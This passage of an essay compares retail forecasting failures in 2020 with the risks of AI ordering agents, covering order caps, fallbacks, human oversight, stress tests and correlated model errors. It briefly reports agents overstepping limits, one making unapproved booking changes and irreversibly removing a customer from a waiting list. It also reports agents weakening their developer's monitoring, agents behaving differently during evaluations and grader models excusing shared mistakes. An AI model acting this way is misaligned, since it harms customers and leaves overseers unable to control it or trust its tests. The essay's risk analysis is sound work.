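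The best experimental support for caps is the spending limit in the beer game, which Long and colleagues describe as a brake on panic buying. It cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, they report a 3% reduction in one part of the paper and 22% in another. The researchers also knew total demand in advance.

A cap also works only when there is a quantity to limit. In August 2026, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* described an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user. It made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't reverse. No size limit would have stopped the removal, because it affected only one person. IMDA treats irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently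 deleting data, as a separate reason to require approval.

Caps on quantity carry over to agents that buy, pay or ship, as long as somebody can raise them in time. The cap would have to apply to the week's total, because an agent could place three orders of 180 packets and stay under a cap of 200 each time. Agents doing other work need limits on the kinds of action they can take.

### A fallback that fits the new conditions

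In 2020, companies could replace a machine-learning forecast with a moving average and keep the rest of the ordering system running. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends designing agents so that some functions keep working when others fail. It also recommends keeping earlier versions, so that a company can return to one known to behave well.

Reverting to an earlier version works well when an update is faulty, but it helps little when conditions change abruptly. The forecasting model that struggled in March 2020 was often the same one that had worked well in February.

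Another recommendation is for agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. But if an ordering agent stops, it orders nothing, so the shelf will be empty when the goods already on order run out. A safer default might be to repeat the last normal order, 100 packets in the pasta example, until a person reviews the situation.

The agent also has to recognise when a case is uncertain. In the command-line experiment by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.5, which was among the best at adapting, still failed to recognise the change in about one in five attempts at altered tasks. The switch to a fallback rule should therefore depend at least partly on something outside the agent, such as a count of empty shelves.

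The fallback rule needs testing too. Simple rules are easy to check, but they can be more volatile than the system they replace. For example, using last week's sales as the forecast would have raised the first panic order from 540 packets to 900.

If a company combines a language model with a conventional ordering rule, as in some of the InventoryBench tests, it can remove the model and keep ordering with the rule. No simple rule like a moving average can replace an agent that writes software or settles disputes with suppliers, so a company that removes such an agent can only give the work to people or leave it undone.

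### Keeping people who can take over

IMDA warns that agents may take over the entry-level tasks through which new staff learn a job, so that basic operational knowledge disappears. It advises companies to identify the core skills in each job and give employees enough training and practice to keep them. The German retailers' experience supports this, because at some of them only a few people could operate the ordering software in exceptional situations, even though staff used it every day. A company where nobody had placed an order for years would presumably have even fewer people who could do so.

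But the record of 2020 is also the best argument against relying on staff. The online grocer's purchasing managers probably did worse than the software they overrode, and keeping skilled people in reserve is expensive. The skills most worth preserving are probably noticing what is missing from the data and deciding which goods matter most, since people did both better than they estimated quantities. A company could keep staff practised in these skills without paying them to check every order.

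IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a standard for the Australian government's own systems, gives the example of a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which the agent runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed.

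This resembles how Hanesbrands supervised its 100,000 forecasting models through reports of unusual results. Reviewing reports works if a problem develops over weeks, but it is less reassuring if an agent can commit a company's money in the minutes before anyone opens one.

People who approve an agent's actions also get tired, or come to trust a system that has usually been right, so IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests and regular audits of whether the approvals still work. The mechanism for stopping an agent may also fail. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, which is a reason not to assume that an override will work.

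### Rehearsing the shock

After the first months of the pandemic, MIT Sloan Management Review recommended testing how models respond to zero demand, tenfold demand or odd inputs such as a negative oil price. This test takes a few minutes for the pasta shop. If demand jumps from 100 packets to 1,000 for one week, the forecast rises to 460 and the rule orders 1,000 + 3 × 360 = 2,080 packets. After eight weeks of zeros, the forecast falls to 100 × 0.6⁸, or less than two packets a week. Either result would prompt a planner to add an order cap or a rule for closed shops before anyone needed it.

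An LLM agent needs many more test runs, because it can order different amounts in identical situations. IMDA recommends testing agents repeatedly, with varied data and small changes, in an environment as close as possible to the real one. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends "chaos testing", in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

The command-line experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests what to disrupt when testing an ordering agent. They altered what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do and how the environment responds. For an ordering agent, the equivalents might be a stock count that stops updating, a supplier's website that goes offline, a new purchase limit and customers who start to hoard.

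A rehearsal covers only the shocks somebody has thought of. H-E-B's managers had practised for an outbreak and still didn't expect the rush on toilet paper. Training on altered tasks helped a small model handle similar new alterations, but helped much less on a harder test. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so an agent that does well in a rehearsal may not do as well in use.

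Rehearsals also help when a company prepares for the wrong shock, because staff still find out who may override the agent, how long it takes to switch to the fallback and whether the switch works. Rehearsal may also be the cheapest of these practices, since a company can do most of it in simulation.

### How general agents differ from ordering software

The ordering systems of 2020 only produced order quantities, which staff could compare with what was on the shelf. Staff also had time to correct errors, because goods took days or weeks to arrive. And the software couldn't email a manager, change its own permissions, or otherwise affect the people who supervised it.

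A general agent can do things that would have helped in 2020, such as reading in January about lockdowns in China, working out that school closures mean more lunches at home, or asking a miller about larger bags of flour. The simulations only partly support this. LLM agents noticed deliveries that would never arrive, but they also mistook noise for change and overreacted to warnings.

The same breadth gives mistakes more ways to spread. In an example from IMDA, one agent invents a stock figure and other agents reorder far too much or too little. If the agents place those orders within seconds, nobody has the night or two that a supermarket planner had. Slowing orders that are hard to cancel would restore some of that time but, like a cap, would also delay necessary purchases.

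More access also makes the source of a mistake harder to find. The Australian Signals Directorate describes chains in which different agents plan, retrieve information and act, making it hard to tell which one caused a wrong payment. In 2020, a planner who saw an absurd order could at least check the forecast, the target and the stock count in turn.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is sensible, but an abrupt change in conditions can alter which tasks are low-risk. In February 2020, few people would have objected to automatic ordering of toilet paper. A month later, those orders affected whether customers could get a basic necessity. A company that classifies risks only when it deploys an agent could miss such a change.

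### Many companies using the same model

If competing companies rely on one model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, they may all make the same mistake at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that, when errors are correlated, applying to a second bank or employer protects people less than they would expect. The same applies to trying a second supermarket. If two shops each run out of pasta on 10% of days, a customer finds none at either on 1% of days if the shortages are independent, but on 10% if they always coincide.

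Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give a third. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, which suggests that using several of the best models may not provide much variety.

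Forecasting is closer to what an ordering agent does. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents were wrong on the same questions. The correlation was 0.68 for agents that used the same model and 0.40 for agents that used different ones. A standard formula converts a correlation r into the equivalent number of independent forecasters among n agents:

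n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten agents with the same model are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters, while ten with different models are equivalent to about 2.2.

For a supplier, such correlations would make errors add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose ten retailers each typically misjudge their orders by 100 packets. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is about 320 packets. With a correlation of 0.40 it is about 680, and with 0.68 about 840. The last two figures assume that ordering errors are as correlated as errors on forecasting questions, which nobody appears to have measured.

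*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. But this measure would also be high for good independent forecasters, because two people who each give an unpredictable event a 50% chance will make the same error however it turns out. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

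Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on people by simulating a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

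Correlated errors also weaken a common safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using redundant agents that check each other's outputs. But when Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, the graders marked some wrong answers as right because they had made the same mistake. They graded models from their own company especially leniently. If one agent misreads a two-week panic as a lasting change, a second agent may misread it too and approve the first agent's output.

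The pandemic is not clear evidence about monoculture. Retailers used different software in 2020, and many had trouble at the same time because the same shock hit them all. In the pasta example, any order-up-to rule with a long lead time would have overshot. A shared model would add to this common exposure, but none of these studies measures by how much. A shared model could also help, because a developer who corrected a fault in it would correct it for every company at once.

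### Did 2020 show that automatic systems are resilient?

The whole record can be read more optimistically. Instacart raised the share of items found from 61% to about 85% by early June. Errors in most American electricity demand forecasts shrank soon after May. Amazon and JD.com said they coped, and the German retailers kept using their ordering software for daily store orders even after freezing its forecasts. On this view, the systems faltered under an extraordinary shock but kept running, and companies repaired them within weeks, so there is no special reason to fear that AI agents would do worse.

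The main reply is that people made the repairs. MIT Sloan Management Review describes managers putting models on hold and reassigning whole teams to figure out what was happening. At Ford, executives became less interested in the usual reports and more likely to request custom analyses, such as one of rail delays at the Mexican port of Veracruz. No forecasting model would have flagged the need for that analysis. Engineers also made the repairs at Instacart.

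A few weeks was also a long time compared with the panic buying. In the pasta example, a three-week repair would be finished only after the surge had ended and both oversized orders had been placed.

Survivorship bias also affects the record. The companies that later published accounts of 2020 were still in business, and most had a success to describe. Suppose 50 of 100 retailers coped well, and 30% of those but only 10% of the others agreed to talk. Then 15 of the 20 accounts would describe success. The number of encouraging stories is therefore poor evidence of how common success was. The true picture may not have been worse, though, because journalists in the spring of 2020 were looking for broken systems, which biased the record the other way.

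Retailers kept most food on sale in 2020 by combining software with the work of their staff. Defenders of the optimistic reading can fairly say that retailers had never run the software without people, but this means the resilience depended on having engineers, planners and store managers who knew the work. An agent might one day diagnose and repair failures itself, and some agents in the command-line experiment did so on a small scale. No system in the retail cases is known to have repaired itself, so those cases can't show how a company would cope if it had handed the repair work to agents too.
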